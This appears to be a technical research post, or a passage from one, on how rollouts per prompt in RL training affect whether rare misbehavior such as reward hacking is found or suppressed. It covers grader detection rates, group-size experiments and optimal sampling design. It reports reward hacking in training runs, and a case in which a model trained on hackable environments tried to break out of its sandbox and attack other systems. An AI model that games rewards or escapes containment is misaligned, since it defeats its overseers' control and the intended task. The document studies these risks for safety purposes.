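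The experiments did not vary the number of rollouts, but a simple calculation shows why it could matter. Each run drew 300 prompts from susceptible users, with five rollouts per prompt, for a total of 1,500. A harmful answer that had a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in each rollout would have an 86% chance of never appearing in the run. With 64 rollouts per prompt, that chance would fall to 15%. Where the reward favors the harmful answer, extra rollouts therefore make it more likely that training will find and reinforce it.

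Eshuijs and colleagues also argue that off-policy training, which learns from outputs the current model did not generate, bypasses this protection, but they report no off-policy run that tests the claim.

### Finding the hack early and repairing the grader

One reply is that discovering a hack early helps if someone inspects the rollouts and repairs the grader. A hack that appears at step 20 is easier to deal with than one that appears after release. How well this works depends on how often inspection catches the hack.

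Suppose an undetected hack earns a reward of 1, and detection deducts *F* points. If the grader detects a share *d* of hacks, the expected reward of a hack is 1 − *dF*. Honest attempts succeed with probability *q* and earn *q* on average. With RLOO, the average direct push on a rare hack is downward only if 1 − *dF* is less than *q*, which means

$$d > \frac{1-q}{F}$$

| Honest success rate *q* | Detection needed if a caught hack scores 0 (*F* = 1) | Detection needed if it scores −1 (*F* = 2) |
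|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% |

If a caught hack loses its reward but incurs no further penalty, honest work earns more on average only when the false-negative rate (the share of hacks the grader misses) is lower than the honest success rate. This condition is harder to meet on difficult prompts, where hacks also compete with fewer successful honest rollouts. False alarms reduce the average reward for honest work, so the false-negative rate must be even lower.

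Larger deductions help less with GRPO than with RLOO. On a prompt that honest attempts never solve, the only hack in a group has an advantage of +√(*G* − 1) if it goes undetected and −√(*G* − 1) if it is detected and given a negative reward, however large the deduction. The break-even detection rate is therefore 50% even for a ten-point deduction, compared with 10% for RLOO. If detected hacks score 0, like the honest failures, even perfect detection produces no downward push. Increasing the group size doesn't change any of these break-even rates.

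*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a grader that sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before calculating advantages. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both of its models. This figure excludes hacks the grader missed, so it can't show whether detection was above the break-even rate.

Another option is to change how the update uses flagged rollouts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) confines what the model learns from them to a removable part of the network. The paper tested this in six environments, with 100%, 50%, 25% and 10% of detectable hacks flagged. The method produced less hacking than a reward penalty at every detection rate, but it often did worse on the intended task.

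Repairing the grader requires less reliable detection than penalizing every hack, because one recognized instance may be enough to reveal the flaw. By the rule of three, a reviewer with an independent 10% chance of catching each instance has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 30. A reviewer who reads 1% of the rollouts and recognizes half of the hacks needs about 600 instances for the same chance. More rollouts supply those instances sooner, but the model also trains on them. In Prime Intellect's runs, a rewarded word could go from near zero to half of all answers in roughly 20 steps.

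However, misses may not be independent, since a reviewer who doesn't recognize a trick will miss it every time. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record of prompts, answers and rewards cannot guarantee detection on its own, because the same record could arise whether or not all the accepted answers are correct. Outside information about correctness is necessary, but a modest amount can help a lot. In their digit task, a correction based on checking one quarter of the accepted answers raised final correctness from 2.2% to 95.2%.

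Inspection can catch reward hacking, but staff can miss problems or fall behind. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company rolled back three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after noticing signs of reward hacking. It changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking. By then, hacks and misconfigurations had begun to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them, and reviewers had dismissed some real problems as false alarms.

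Leaving hackable flaws in training environments can affect a model's behavior outside those tasks. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, which the company's production models did not do to the same degree.

Developers can avoid some of this risk by looking for hacks before training on the rollouts. Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the untrained model and scored them with both the original tests and the stronger ones. The tasks where the two sets of tests disagreed were largely those that later rewarded wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). Sampling from a fixed model can reveal a flaw in the tests without training the model to exploit it, though 16 rollouts per task will usually miss a hack that appears in only one of 1,000 rollouts.

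## What training experiments show about the number of rollouts per prompt

Most experiments on group size train models on mathematics and measure accuracy. They are still relevant to misbehavior because the grader penalizes wrong answers too. But wrong answers are common, often half or more of a model's attempts at the start of training, and rare failures may respond differently to group size.

A fair comparison also keeps the total number of rollouts the same. Otherwise, larger groups may do better only because they used more rollouts.

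### The best group size rises with the budget

The most thorough study, *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), used about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s. The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number of rollouts per prompt ranged from 8 to 2,048, and the number of prompts per step from 32 to 1,024. Smaller sets of runs used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

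Cheng and colleagues trained separately on easy and hard problems. The easy set had 6,000 problems that the untrained model solved in 30% to 60% of 16 attempts, and the hard set had 5,000 that it solved at most once in 16. Each set had 300 validation problems, and the main measure was average accuracy on these, with four answers per problem.

For each total number of rollouts, Cheng and colleagues identified the group size that had reached the highest accuracy. With 32 prompts per step, small groups improved quickly and then leveled off, while larger groups started slowly but kept improving for longer. The best group size therefore rose with the total number of rollouts, up to a limit. An earlier web version of the study gives numerical values for these limits.

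| Model and problem set | Best group size at high budgets |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, easy | 512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard | 128 |
| Qwen3-4B, easy | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard | still improving at 32 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, easy | 16 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, groups of up to 2,048 rollouts did no better than groups of 512 on the easy set, and groups of 512 did worse than smaller ones on the hard set. The largest group size that still helps also depends on the number of training problems. With 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, accuracy peaked at a group size of 256. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training problems but not on new ones. The best size for the easy sets alone varied from 16 to 512, so a developer can't just copy 512.

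Training reward would also be a misleading guide to how many rollouts to use per prompt. With equal compute, Cheng and colleagues found that smaller groups often earned more reward on the training problems, even where larger groups did better on validation problems. Smaller groups allow more passes over the training set, and they quickly improve the model on the problems that are already easiest for it.

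Another set of comparisons kept the number of rollouts per step constant, so more rollouts per prompt meant fewer prompts. On easy problems, using more prompts worked better in runs with few steps, while using more rollouts per prompt worked better in runs with many. Hard problems showed no consistent pattern. When only one of the two numbers changed, rollouts per prompt affected accuracy more than the number of prompts did. On the easy set, accuracy varied by 9.2% with the number of rollouts per prompt and by 1.9% with the number of prompts. On the hard set, it varied by 3.1% and 2.2%, respectively.

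In these results, group size and learning rate changed together. Cheng and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the number of rollouts per step, so runs with groups 64 times as large used eight times the learning rate. Their preliminary tests supported this choice, since models learned more slowly at a constant rate. But F-GRPO's experiments showed that changing the learning rate alone can produce much of what looks like an effect of the training method.

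Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar pattern with much smaller groups. They trained seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with group sizes of 4, 8, 16 and 32. For the same number of training problems, groups of 32 gave the lowest error, but they also used eight times as many rollouts as groups of 4. When runs were compared at equal compute, small groups were best at low compute budgets and large groups at high ones. The paper lists a single learning rate for all experiments, which suggests the pattern doesn't depend on raising the rate with the group size.

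### Why larger groups helped

For a single problem, theory slightly favors small groups. Cheng and colleagues consider a model with a separate adjustable score for each answer. After *t* updates with *G* rollouts each, its expected shortfall from the best possible performance is at most on the order of

$$\frac{A}{G\,t} + \frac{B}{t}$$

where *A* and *B* are constants and *B* is much smaller than *A*. The first term depends only on the total number of rollouts, *Gt*. The second shrinks only with more updates, so at a fixed total it is better to make many small updates than a few large ones.

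The experiments showed the opposite, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to *interference*, where an update that helps the model on one problem can hurt it on another. They compared groups of 8 and 128 rollouts on the easy set, using the same total number of rollouts by making sixteen passes over the problems with the smaller groups and one with the larger. After training, the model almost never solved some problems that it had previously solved at least 30% of the time. The larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

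Interference matters for misbehavior too, because training on some prompts may cause the model to misbehave on others that it handled safely at first. When a behavior is rare, interference could also undo the effect of a penalty before the behavior appears again. Larger groups might reduce this problem, but the experiments tracked correct answers, not harmful ones.

In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the benefit of larger groups came from training on more rollouts rather than from a more accurate baseline. They compared three settings, all with 128 prompts per step. The first used 256 rollouts per prompt both to calculate the advantages and to update the model, and the second used 64 for both. The third calculated advantages from 256 rollouts but updated on a random 64 of them. It did about as well as the second and worse than the first. The same would be expected for a rare failure,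 because a random quarter of the rollouts leaves out, on average, three quarters of the failures, and the model receives no direct penalty for those.

Larger groups also did better at high budgets in tests with PPO, which doesn't use a group baseline, though the larger sizes differed little on easy problems. Group size therefore seems to affect the model's final performance as well as how fast it learns. By contrast, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, found that details such as normalization and problem order mainly changed efficiency and had little effect on final performance.

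### When all four answers have to be right

Average accuracy says little about reliability, so Cheng and colleagues also report *worst@k*, the share of problems on which all *k* sampled answers are correct. Its counterpart is *best@k*, the share on which at least one of *k* is correct (the same as pass@k). For a problem that the model fails with probability *f*, the expected values are

$$\text{worst@}k = (1-f)^k, \qquad \text{best@}k = 1 - f^k$$

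The reported figures average these over the validation problems, with *k* = 4. Worst@4 gives no point for a problem if any of its four answers fails, so it is the closest these experiments come to measuring rare failure.

At the largest budget, worst@4 peaked at a larger group size than best@4 on the easy set and at a smaller one on the hard set. Cheng and colleagues also tested an extremely hard set of problems that the untrained model had failed in all 128 attempts. On that set, worst@4 was highest with groups of 64, and groups of 256 could score lower on worst@4 even though they scored higher on best@4.

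The easy-set result is good evidence that larger groups can make a model more reliable, because the comparison held the total number of rollouts fixed and the grader gave every failure a lower reward than a success. The result is harder to extend to failures that are rare from the start, as some made-up pools of problems show.

| Failure rate | Average accuracy | Worst@4 | Best@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
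| 50% on every problem | 50% | 6.3% | 93.8% |
| 0% on half the problems, 100% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 on every problem | 99% | 96.1% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 on every problem | 99.9% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 on every problem | 99.99% | 99.96% | almost 100% |

In the first two rows, worst@4 rises from 6.3% to 50% although the model fails just as often, because the failures are concentrated on fewer problems. A higher worst@4 therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures. In the last two rows, failures become ten times rarer, but worst@4 rises by only 0.36 percentage points. In a validation set of 300, that is about one problem, which is too small a difference to detect.

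One of the study's comparisons is slightly more relevant to rare failures. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three mixtures of 5,000 problems, with groups of eight or 64 rollouts, and tested it on problems of different difficulty. At high budgets, the larger groups usually did better. The exception was a set of very easy problems, which the untrained model solved 60% to 90% of the time. Group size made little difference there. Replacing half the easy training problems with very easy ones did not help either, even on the very easy test.

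So the advantage of larger groups may shrink as failures become less common. I think this is weak evidence, since failure rates of 10% to 40% are still far from one in 1,000 and average accuracy has less room to improve on very easy problems. But it is a reason not to assume that an advantage measured on common failures carries over to rare ones.

The results on hard problems concern a different case, in which the rare behavior earns a reward. Larger groups contained more of the rare correct solutions, which training then reinforced. SimHack uses the same mechanism to explain why hacking started earlier with larger groups.

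### Two rollouts per prompt

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that two rollouts per prompt are enough. In a group of two, GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1, or gives both zero if their rewards are the same. They argue that GRPO works by comparing good answers with bad ones in this way, and that a larger group only makes the estimate less noisy. Including more prompts in each training step can offset the extra noise from smaller groups.

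One study trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Using two rollouts per prompt reached 98.1% of the average performance of using 16, in 21% of the training time. The rollout budgets were not equal, because training with two per prompt used 150,000 rollouts in total, or 12.5% of the 1.2 million used with 16. In a longer run, new samples replaced any group whose rollouts all received the same reward, and training with two rollouts per prompt overtook training with 16 in less time.

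This may be consistent with the finding that larger groups do better at high budgets. Even the runs with groups of 16 used far fewer rollouts than BroRL's 10 to 20 million, and small groups also did best at low budgets in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

Retaining 98.1% of performance is impressive for mathematics but could be very poor for safety. If a model behaved well 99.9% of the time, retaining 98.1% of that would mean behaving well 98.0% of the time, which would raise its failure rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 50. Even in mathematics, some losses were larger than the average. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 24.9% accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems when trained with groups of two rollouts and 27.0% with groups of 16. It solved 46.8% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts with groups of two and 56.4% with groups of 16.

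In *It Takes Two*, Wu and colleagues also show that in a group of two, a rollout's advantage is on average its reward minus the model's success probability, without the division that gives rare failures extra weight in larger groups. They treat the missing division as a design choice whose value is still an open question, but it is a significant weakness when failures are rare. The formula by Bay and Yearick gives the following average weights.

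| Group size | Failure rate 1 in 1,000 | Failure rate 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.0039 | 0.48 |

Reducing the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 2 cuts the weight on the common failure by about half and the weight on the rare one by about three quarters. A mathematics benchmark would mostly reflect the change for common failures.

Wu and colleagues also address the worry that two rollouts are too few to find a rare correct answer. Suppose a run visits a prompt *m* times and samples two rollouts on each visit, with success probability *p*ᵢ on visit *i*. Then the chance of at least one correct answer is

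$$1 - \prod_{i=0}^{m-1}(1-p_i)^2 \;\ge\; 1-(1-p_0)^{2m}$$

provided that training never pushes the success probability below its starting value *p*₀. The right-hand side is the chance from sampling all 2*m* rollouts at the start. Small groups therefore lose nothing at an equal total, and they gain if the model improves between visits.

If training makes a penalized behavior less likely, spreading the rollouts over many visits to a prompt catches fewer instances than sampling them all at the start, because the behavior becomes rarer. If the behavior instead becomes more common during training, as an unnoticed side effect of other updates, repeated visits are more likely to find it.

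Repeated visits to a prompt also seem to reduce accuracy very little. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training data constant while repeating smaller sets of problems more often. Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference to the final error, while 100 repetitions led to overfitting. At eight rollouts per visit, 25 visits give a prompt 200 rollouts. That raises the chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 behavior on that prompt from 0.8% after one visit to 18%, if the probability stays constant. However, the training set then contains only one twenty-fifth as many different prompts.

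### Rewards from a judge or a reward model

The experiments so far used rewards that depend only on whether an answer is correct. In RLHF, a learned reward model scores each answer on a continuous scale. Two answers almost never get the same score, so nearly every group is mixed. In a group of two, a harmful answer paired with a good one gets an advantage of −1, but so does a harmless answer that scores only slightly lower than the other. In a group of eight, a harmful answer that scores far below seven similar ones gets close to −2.65. This is a reason to expect two rollouts to work less well with a reward model, but Wu and colleagues leave continuous rewards to future work.

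The closest experiment comes from a team at Meta, separate from the BroRL team despite the similar names. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide whether content breaks the company's rules. The reward gave equal weight to verdict correctness, format, length and reasoning quality. The reasoning score came from a language model or human-provided annotations.

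The study varied the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 128 on two moderation tasks. The scores below are probably recall at 90% precision, the study's main measure. This is the share of violations the model catches when its threshold is set so that 90% of the items it flags are real violations.

| Task | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
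| Task 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Task 2 gained little beyond 32 rollouts, whereas Task 1 hardly improved until 32, more than doubled at 64 and then fell at 128. Batch size may explain part of this. In a separate test on Task 1, raising the effective batch size from 128 to 1,024 increased recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.81, a bigger gain than any in the table. Larger groups also mean larger batches unless the number of prompts falls, so the table doesn't show how much of the change comes from group size alone.

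Liu and colleagues at Meta studied safety, but the failures in their study are a classifier's wrong verdicts, which are common. More usefully, they report that the judge model's capacity limited how many rollouts they could use, particularly when it had to check several criteria at once. A developer who relies on a judge to spot misbehavior faces the same limit, because every extra rollout has to be graded as well as generated.

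Their method for choosing training examples would also discard most rare failures. They sampled six answers to each of 677 examples and found 61 on which the answers disagreed. Training on only those 61 gave an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set, so the method greatly reduces the training data needed when the aim is accuracy. But six correct answers in a row only rule out failure rates above 39%, so an example on which the model fails once in 1,000 tries would almost always be removed.

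### The missing experiment

None of these experiments both varies the group size at a fixed total number of rollouts and measures a rare behavior that the grader penalizes. Cheng and colleagues fixed the total, but the failures they studied were common. SimHack counted a specific misbehavior, but the grader rewarded it, and larger groups also meant more total rollouts. Chen and colleagues measured harmful answers directly, in training runs with groups of eight.

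A suitable experiment would start with a behavior with a known elicitation probability, say one in 1,000, and a grader that reliably marks it down. It would compare group sizes such as 2, 8, 64 and 512 with the same total number of rollouts, tuning the learning rate separately for each. It would also need to separate two ways of accommodating larger groups, because theory predicts different results for them. The table shows the predicted change in the total push against a one-in-1,000 failure when group size rises from eight to 64. It assumes a constant learning rate and a failure rate that is the same on every prompt and changes little during the run.

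| What pays for the larger groups | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth as many prompts per step | no change | about 3 times as large |
| One eighth as many steps | one eighth as large | about 0.4 times as large |

If these predictions hold, larger GRPO groups suppress rare failures better only when the extra rollouts come from using fewer prompts per step. Interference between prompts could easily change this, as it seems to have done for accuracy.

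Measuring the outcome would require more sampled answers than the accuracy experiments did. If training reduced the behavior to one in 10,000 answers, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten instances. A sample of that size is roughly 80 times as large as the one Cheng and colleagues used for each validation score, and the experiment would need one for every group size and every repeated run. Some of the answers should come from prompts outside the training set, since a behavior that fades only on the prompts where it was penalized could still appear after release.

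## Splitting a fixed budget in advance

The fourth premise was that adding or moving rollouts is a good way to make a rare behavior appear. The simplest way to act on it is to choose, before the run starts, how many prompts to use and how many rollouts to sample on each. Statisticians call this an *optimal design* problem, which means deciding where to take a limited number of measurements to learn a stated quantity as precisely as possible.

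The best split depends on what the developer wants to learn. Suppose the budget is 64 rollouts and the prompts come at random from the concentrated pool, where 1% of prompts elicit the behavior in 10% of rollouts and the others never do. The table gives the chance of seeing the behavior at least once, and the chance of seeing it at least twice on the same prompt, which would be strong evidence that the prompt is among the 1%.

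| Prompts × rollouts per prompt | At least one instance | At least two on the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 1 | 6.2% | 0% |
| 32 × 2 | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| 16 × 4 | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| 8 × 8 | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 × 16 | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 × 32 | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 1 × 64 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A budget of 64 rollouts is most likely to reveal the misbehavior at least once if each rollout uses a different prompt. The best split for identifying a bad prompt is four prompts with 16 rollouts each, although the chance of success is still only 1.9%.

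### Seeing the behavior at least once

For this goal, fresh prompts with one rollout each never do worse than repeats, however unevenly the behavior is spread over the pool. To prove it, let *P* be the elicitation probability of a randomly drawn prompt. All *K* rollouts on that prompt miss the behavior with probability (1 − *P*)^*K*. If a developer draws *n* prompts independently and samples *K* rollouts on each, the chance of missing the behavior everywhere is

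$$\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(1-P)^K\right]\right)^n$$

where the expectation is an average over the pool. Spending the same *nK* rollouts on *nK* fresh prompts gives a miss probability of (E[1 − *P*])^(*nK*). The function *x*^*K* is convex, meaning that its graph bends upward, and the average of a convex function is never below the function of the average (Jensen's inequality). Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-P)^K\right] \;\ge\; \left(\mathbb{E}[1-P]\right)^K$$

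and raising both sides to the power *n* gives the result. The two sides are equal if every prompt has the same elicitation probability, as in the even pool, where the split makes no difference.

The expected number of instances is 0.064 for every split. With all 64 rollouts on one prompt, however, there are no instances 99% of the time and about six when the prompt is a bad one. The extra five don't help a developer who needs to see only one.

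The benefit of spreading rollouts across more prompts depends on how often the bad prompts elicit the behavior. In the concentrated pool, switching from one rollout on each of 64 prompts to eight on each of eight prompts cuts the chance of seeing the behavior by 28%. If the bad prompts elicited it only once in 1,000 rollouts, a group of eight would hardly ever contain two instances, and the chance would fall by less than half a percent. The split therefore barely matters for behaviors that are very rare on every prompt.

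The proof also assumes that fresh prompts from the same source are unlimited and that using them takes no extra resources. A real pool can run out. If only one prompt in a pool of 100 ever elicits the behavior, and does so 10% of the time, a single rollout on each prompt has a 10% chance of catching it. Any further rollouts must repeat prompts, but eight rollouts per prompt raise the chance to 57%. Spreading the rollouts as evenly as possible is still best if nothing distinguishes the prompts beforehand.

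New prompts can also be expensive, since someone has to write them and a task for a coding agent may need its own repository and tests. In the concentrated pool, the best number of rollouts per prompt rises from one to four if adding a prompt costs as much as one rollout, and to 11 if it costs as much as ten. In the even pool, another rollout on the same prompt is as likely to find misbehavior as a rollout on a new one, so if new prompts cost anything, it is cheapest to put every rollout on one prompt.

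RLOO and GRPO compare rollouts on the same prompt, so they need at least two per prompt to get any signal. If the model succeeds on these prompts whenever it does not misbehave, 32 groups of two have a 5.6% chance of producing a mixed group that contains the behavior, compared with 5.4% for 16 groups of four and 4.5% for eight groups of eight. Very small groups keep most of the advantage of covering many prompts, but GRPO gives rare failures less weight in them than in larger groups. A method with a critic, such as PPO, can train on one rollout per prompt.

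### Estimating the average rate

A developer might instead want to know how common the behavior is across the pool, perhaps to decide whether it needs attention. The error in that estimate has two sources. Prompts differ from one another, and rollouts on the same prompt differ by chance. Write σ_b² for the variance of the elicitation probability between prompts and σ_w² for the average variance of single rollouts within a prompt. With *n* prompts and *K* rollouts on each, the variance of the estimated average is

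$$V = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}$$

More rollouts per prompt shrink only the second term. If a new prompt costs *c*_p and each rollout costs *c*_r, a budget *B* pays for *n* = *B*/(*c*_p + *Kc*_r) prompts. Substituting this for *n* and multiplying out gives

$$B\,V = c_p\sigma_b^2 + c_r\sigma_w^2 + K c_r \sigma_b^2 + \frac{c_p \sigma_w^2}{K}$$

Only the last two terms depend on *K*. One rises with it and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

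$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

or 1 if the formula gives less than 1. Repeats are worthwhile when prompts are expensive, when rollouts on one prompt vary a lot, or when the prompts are much alike.

Tang, Chen and He (2026) arrive at this rule in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, which studies how far the measured performance of an RLHF-trained model can differ from its true average. In their cost model, *c*_p is the cost of processing the prompt, which happens only once because later answers can reuse that work, and *c*_r is the cost of generating each answer. For a short question with a long answer, *c*_p/*c*_r is probably well below 1.

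They also consider a "uniform cost", where the budget limits only the total number of rollouts, and find that one rollout per prompt is best. This corresponds to a cost ratio of zero in the formula, not one, because new prompts are free. A cruder version of their rule, which uses the range of possible rewards instead of measured variances, sets *K* to the cost ratio raised to the power 2/3.

In the concentrated pool, the variance between prompts, σ_b², is 0.01 × 0.1² − 0.001² = 0.000099. The variance within prompts, σ_w², is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009, about nine times as large. These variances give the following best numbers of rollouts per prompt.

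| Cost of a new prompt, in rollouts | To see the behavior once | To estimate the average rate | Tang and colleagues' cruder rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 9.5 | 4.6 |

Small changes in the number of rollouts per prompt have only a modest effect on the variance. At a cost ratio of 1, the variance is 19% higher with eight rollouts per prompt than with three, and 25% higher with one. A developer who uses groups of eight for other reasons therefore loses little. Very large groups are wasteful, since 64 rollouts per prompt make the variance 4.6 times as large as three do.

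The total budget matters much more than how it is split across prompts. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with a standard error one-tenth of that rate takes about 100,000 rollouts at one rollout per prompt, or about 170,000 at eight per prompt. With 64 rollouts in total, the standard error would be at least four times the rate itself.

Tang and colleagues' theoretical analysis concerns the average reward of a model that is no longer changing. Applying it to misbehavior requires the variances of the misbehavior, which may be very different from those of the reward. On a set of mathematics problems, most of the variance in reward comes from differences in difficulty, and a behavior that appears once in 1,000 rollouts hardly affects it. A split tuned to the reward could therefore be a poor one for the behavior.

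### Giving some categories more rollouts

The two-stage rule gives every prompt the same number of rollouts. A developer who can sort the prompts beforehand, for example into ordinary tasks and tasks with a known way to cheat, can do better. The classic result comes from survey sampling. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, considered a population divided into strata, or groups, with a fixed total number of observations to share among them. The estimate of the overall average is most precise when the sample size *m* for each stratum *i* satisfies

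$$m_i \;\propto\; M_i\,S_i$$

where *M* is the size of the stratum and *S* is the standard deviation within it. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe a dispute over who first derived some of the basic results of sampling theory, but credit Neyman's paper with a pivotal role in turning the mathematics into plans for real surveys.

For a rare behavior with rate *p*, the standard deviation of a single rollout is close to √*p*. A category in which the behavior is 100 times as common should therefore get only about ten times as many rollouts for its size. Suppose a risky category holds 10% of the prompts and has a misbehavior rate of 0.91%, while the rest have a rate of 0.01%, so that the average is again 0.1%. Neyman's rule assigns 51% of the rollouts to the risky category. With one rollout per prompt, this allocation reaches the same precision as proportional sampling with about a third as many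 rollouts.

This gain depends on knowing which category is risky. If the developer swapped the two standard deviations, the rule would allocate just over 1% of the rollouts to the category that causes most of the misbehavior, and the variance would be about eight times that of proportional sampling. Neyman gave the same warning and recommended sampling in proportion to size when the variation is unknown. The Institute for Social Problems in Warsaw did adjust its sample sizes for a survey of Polish workers, because the survey's main quantities all rose and fell with the number of workers in a district. Neyman noted that a preliminary inquiry could supply the standard deviations in such cases.

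He also doubted the wisdom of skipping districts with few workers altogether, since together they might hold as many workers as the industrial districts, living in different conditions. The same caution applies to ordinary prompts that look safe, since some of GPT-5.4's failures appeared on those prompts but not on the ones OpenAI had selected.

The paper also gives a reason to spread rollouts across many prompts. Italian statisticians had kept all the census records from 29 districts as a sample. Neyman argued that a sample of the same size drawn from thousands of small units would be much safer than one drawn from a few dozen large ones, because people in the same district tend to be alike. Rollouts on the same prompt also tend to be alike.

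### Finding the worst prompt

Spreading rollouts across more prompts doesn't help a developer bound the elicitation probability on each individual prompt, because clean rollouts on one prompt are no evidence about another. By the rule of three, ruling out an elicitation probability above 1% on one prompt with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean rollouts, so doing this for each of 100 prompts takes about 30,000.

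This gets cheaper if prompts share features that predict how the model behaves on them, because a rollout on one prompt then also provides information about others. The standard theory assumes a linear model. Each prompt *x* has a list of *k* known features *f*(*x*), and the expected result of a measurement is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. A design ξ specifies the share of the measurements that each prompt receives. Two quantities describe how good it is:

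$$M(\xi)=\sum_x \xi(x)\,f(x)f(x)^\top, \qquad d(x,\xi)=f(x)^\top M(\xi)^{-1} f(x)$$

The matrix *M* measures how much information the design gives about the weights. With *N* measurements that each have noise variance σ², the prediction for prompt *x* has variance σ²*d*(*x*, ξ)/*N*.

One aim is to maximize the determinant of *M*, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about the weights. This is called *D-optimal* design. Another aim is to minimize the largest value of *d*, which makes the least certain prediction as precise as possible. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960) proved in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* that the same designs achieve both, and that the largest *d* is then exactly *k*. The least certain prediction therefore has variance *k*σ²/*N*, regardless of how many prompts are in the pool. With 20 features and 2,000 measurements, that is 1% of the variance of a single measurement.

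Each prompt must get a whole number of measurements. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this makes finding the exact best allocation a hard combinatorial problem. When *N* is large, though, rounding an allocation computed without this restriction comes close to the best one.

The theorem bounds the error of every prediction. If these errors are all small, the prompt with the highest predicted rate must produce misbehavior almost as often as the worst prompt. The weakness is the assumption that the rate is linear in the features. Suppose the only features are a constant and the prompt's length, so that the predicted rate is a straight line in length. The optimal design puts half the measurements on the shortest prompts and half on the longest, because measurements at the ends determine a line best. If the model misbehaved only on prompts of medium length,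 this design would never sample those prompts and would predict low rates for them.

Without the assumption, each prompt has its own unknown rate, so *k* equals the number of prompts. The optimal design is then an equal split, and each prompt again needs its own hundreds of rollouts. The equal noise variance is another simplification, since the noise in a yes-or-no result depends on the unknown rate.

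### Optimal design for preference data

Researchers have already applied this theory to a related problem in RLHF, choosing which answers people should compare. The measurements in that problem are the expensive human labels used to train the reward model.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) studies how to choose questions from a set when a person will rank several answers to each one chosen. It assumes that an answer's value is a weighted sum of *d* known features. Because one ranking gives information about several answers at once, the paper extends the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from single feature lists to matrices. Its algorithm is called Dope.

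1. For each question, list the differences between the features of every pair of answers.
2. Find the distribution over questions that maximizes the determinant of the information matrix.
3. Draw questions from that distribution and have people rank the answers.
4. Fit the weights to the rankings and use them to order the answers to all the questions.

Nothing in step 2 depends on the rankings, so the developer can choose all the questions before any labeling begins. With ratings of individual answers instead of rankings, the squared prediction error for the worst question falls roughly as *d*²/*n* after *n* queries, regardless of how many questions there are. Uniform sampling lacks this guarantee. In the paper's counterexample, all the questions but one have the same features, and only the exception provides information about a certain weight. With 2,000 such questions, uniform sampling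 would pick the exception once in 2,000 draws on average, while the optimal design picks it often. The design can therefore sample a prompt more often before anyone has seen a result on it, if the prompt is unusual in a way the features capture.

The experiments used 2,000 questions from each of two public datasets. On Nectar, Dope needed 150 queries to match the best competing method's result with 500. On Anthropic's preference data, it needed 300 instead of 1,000. However, the feedback was simulated from a linear model fitted to the real rankings, so the central assumption was guaranteed to hold. Mukherjee and colleagues leave tests on actual language-model reward models to future work.

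Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, choose pairs of answers instead of whole lists. They also assume that reward is linear, in a known embedding (a list of *d* numbers that represents the prompt and answer). They model the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other as a logistic function of the difference in reward (the Bradley–Terry model). They measure failure by the largest gap in reward, over all prompts, between the best available answer and the one that the fitted reward model picks. After *T* labels, their method keeps this gap below roughly *d*/√*T*, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

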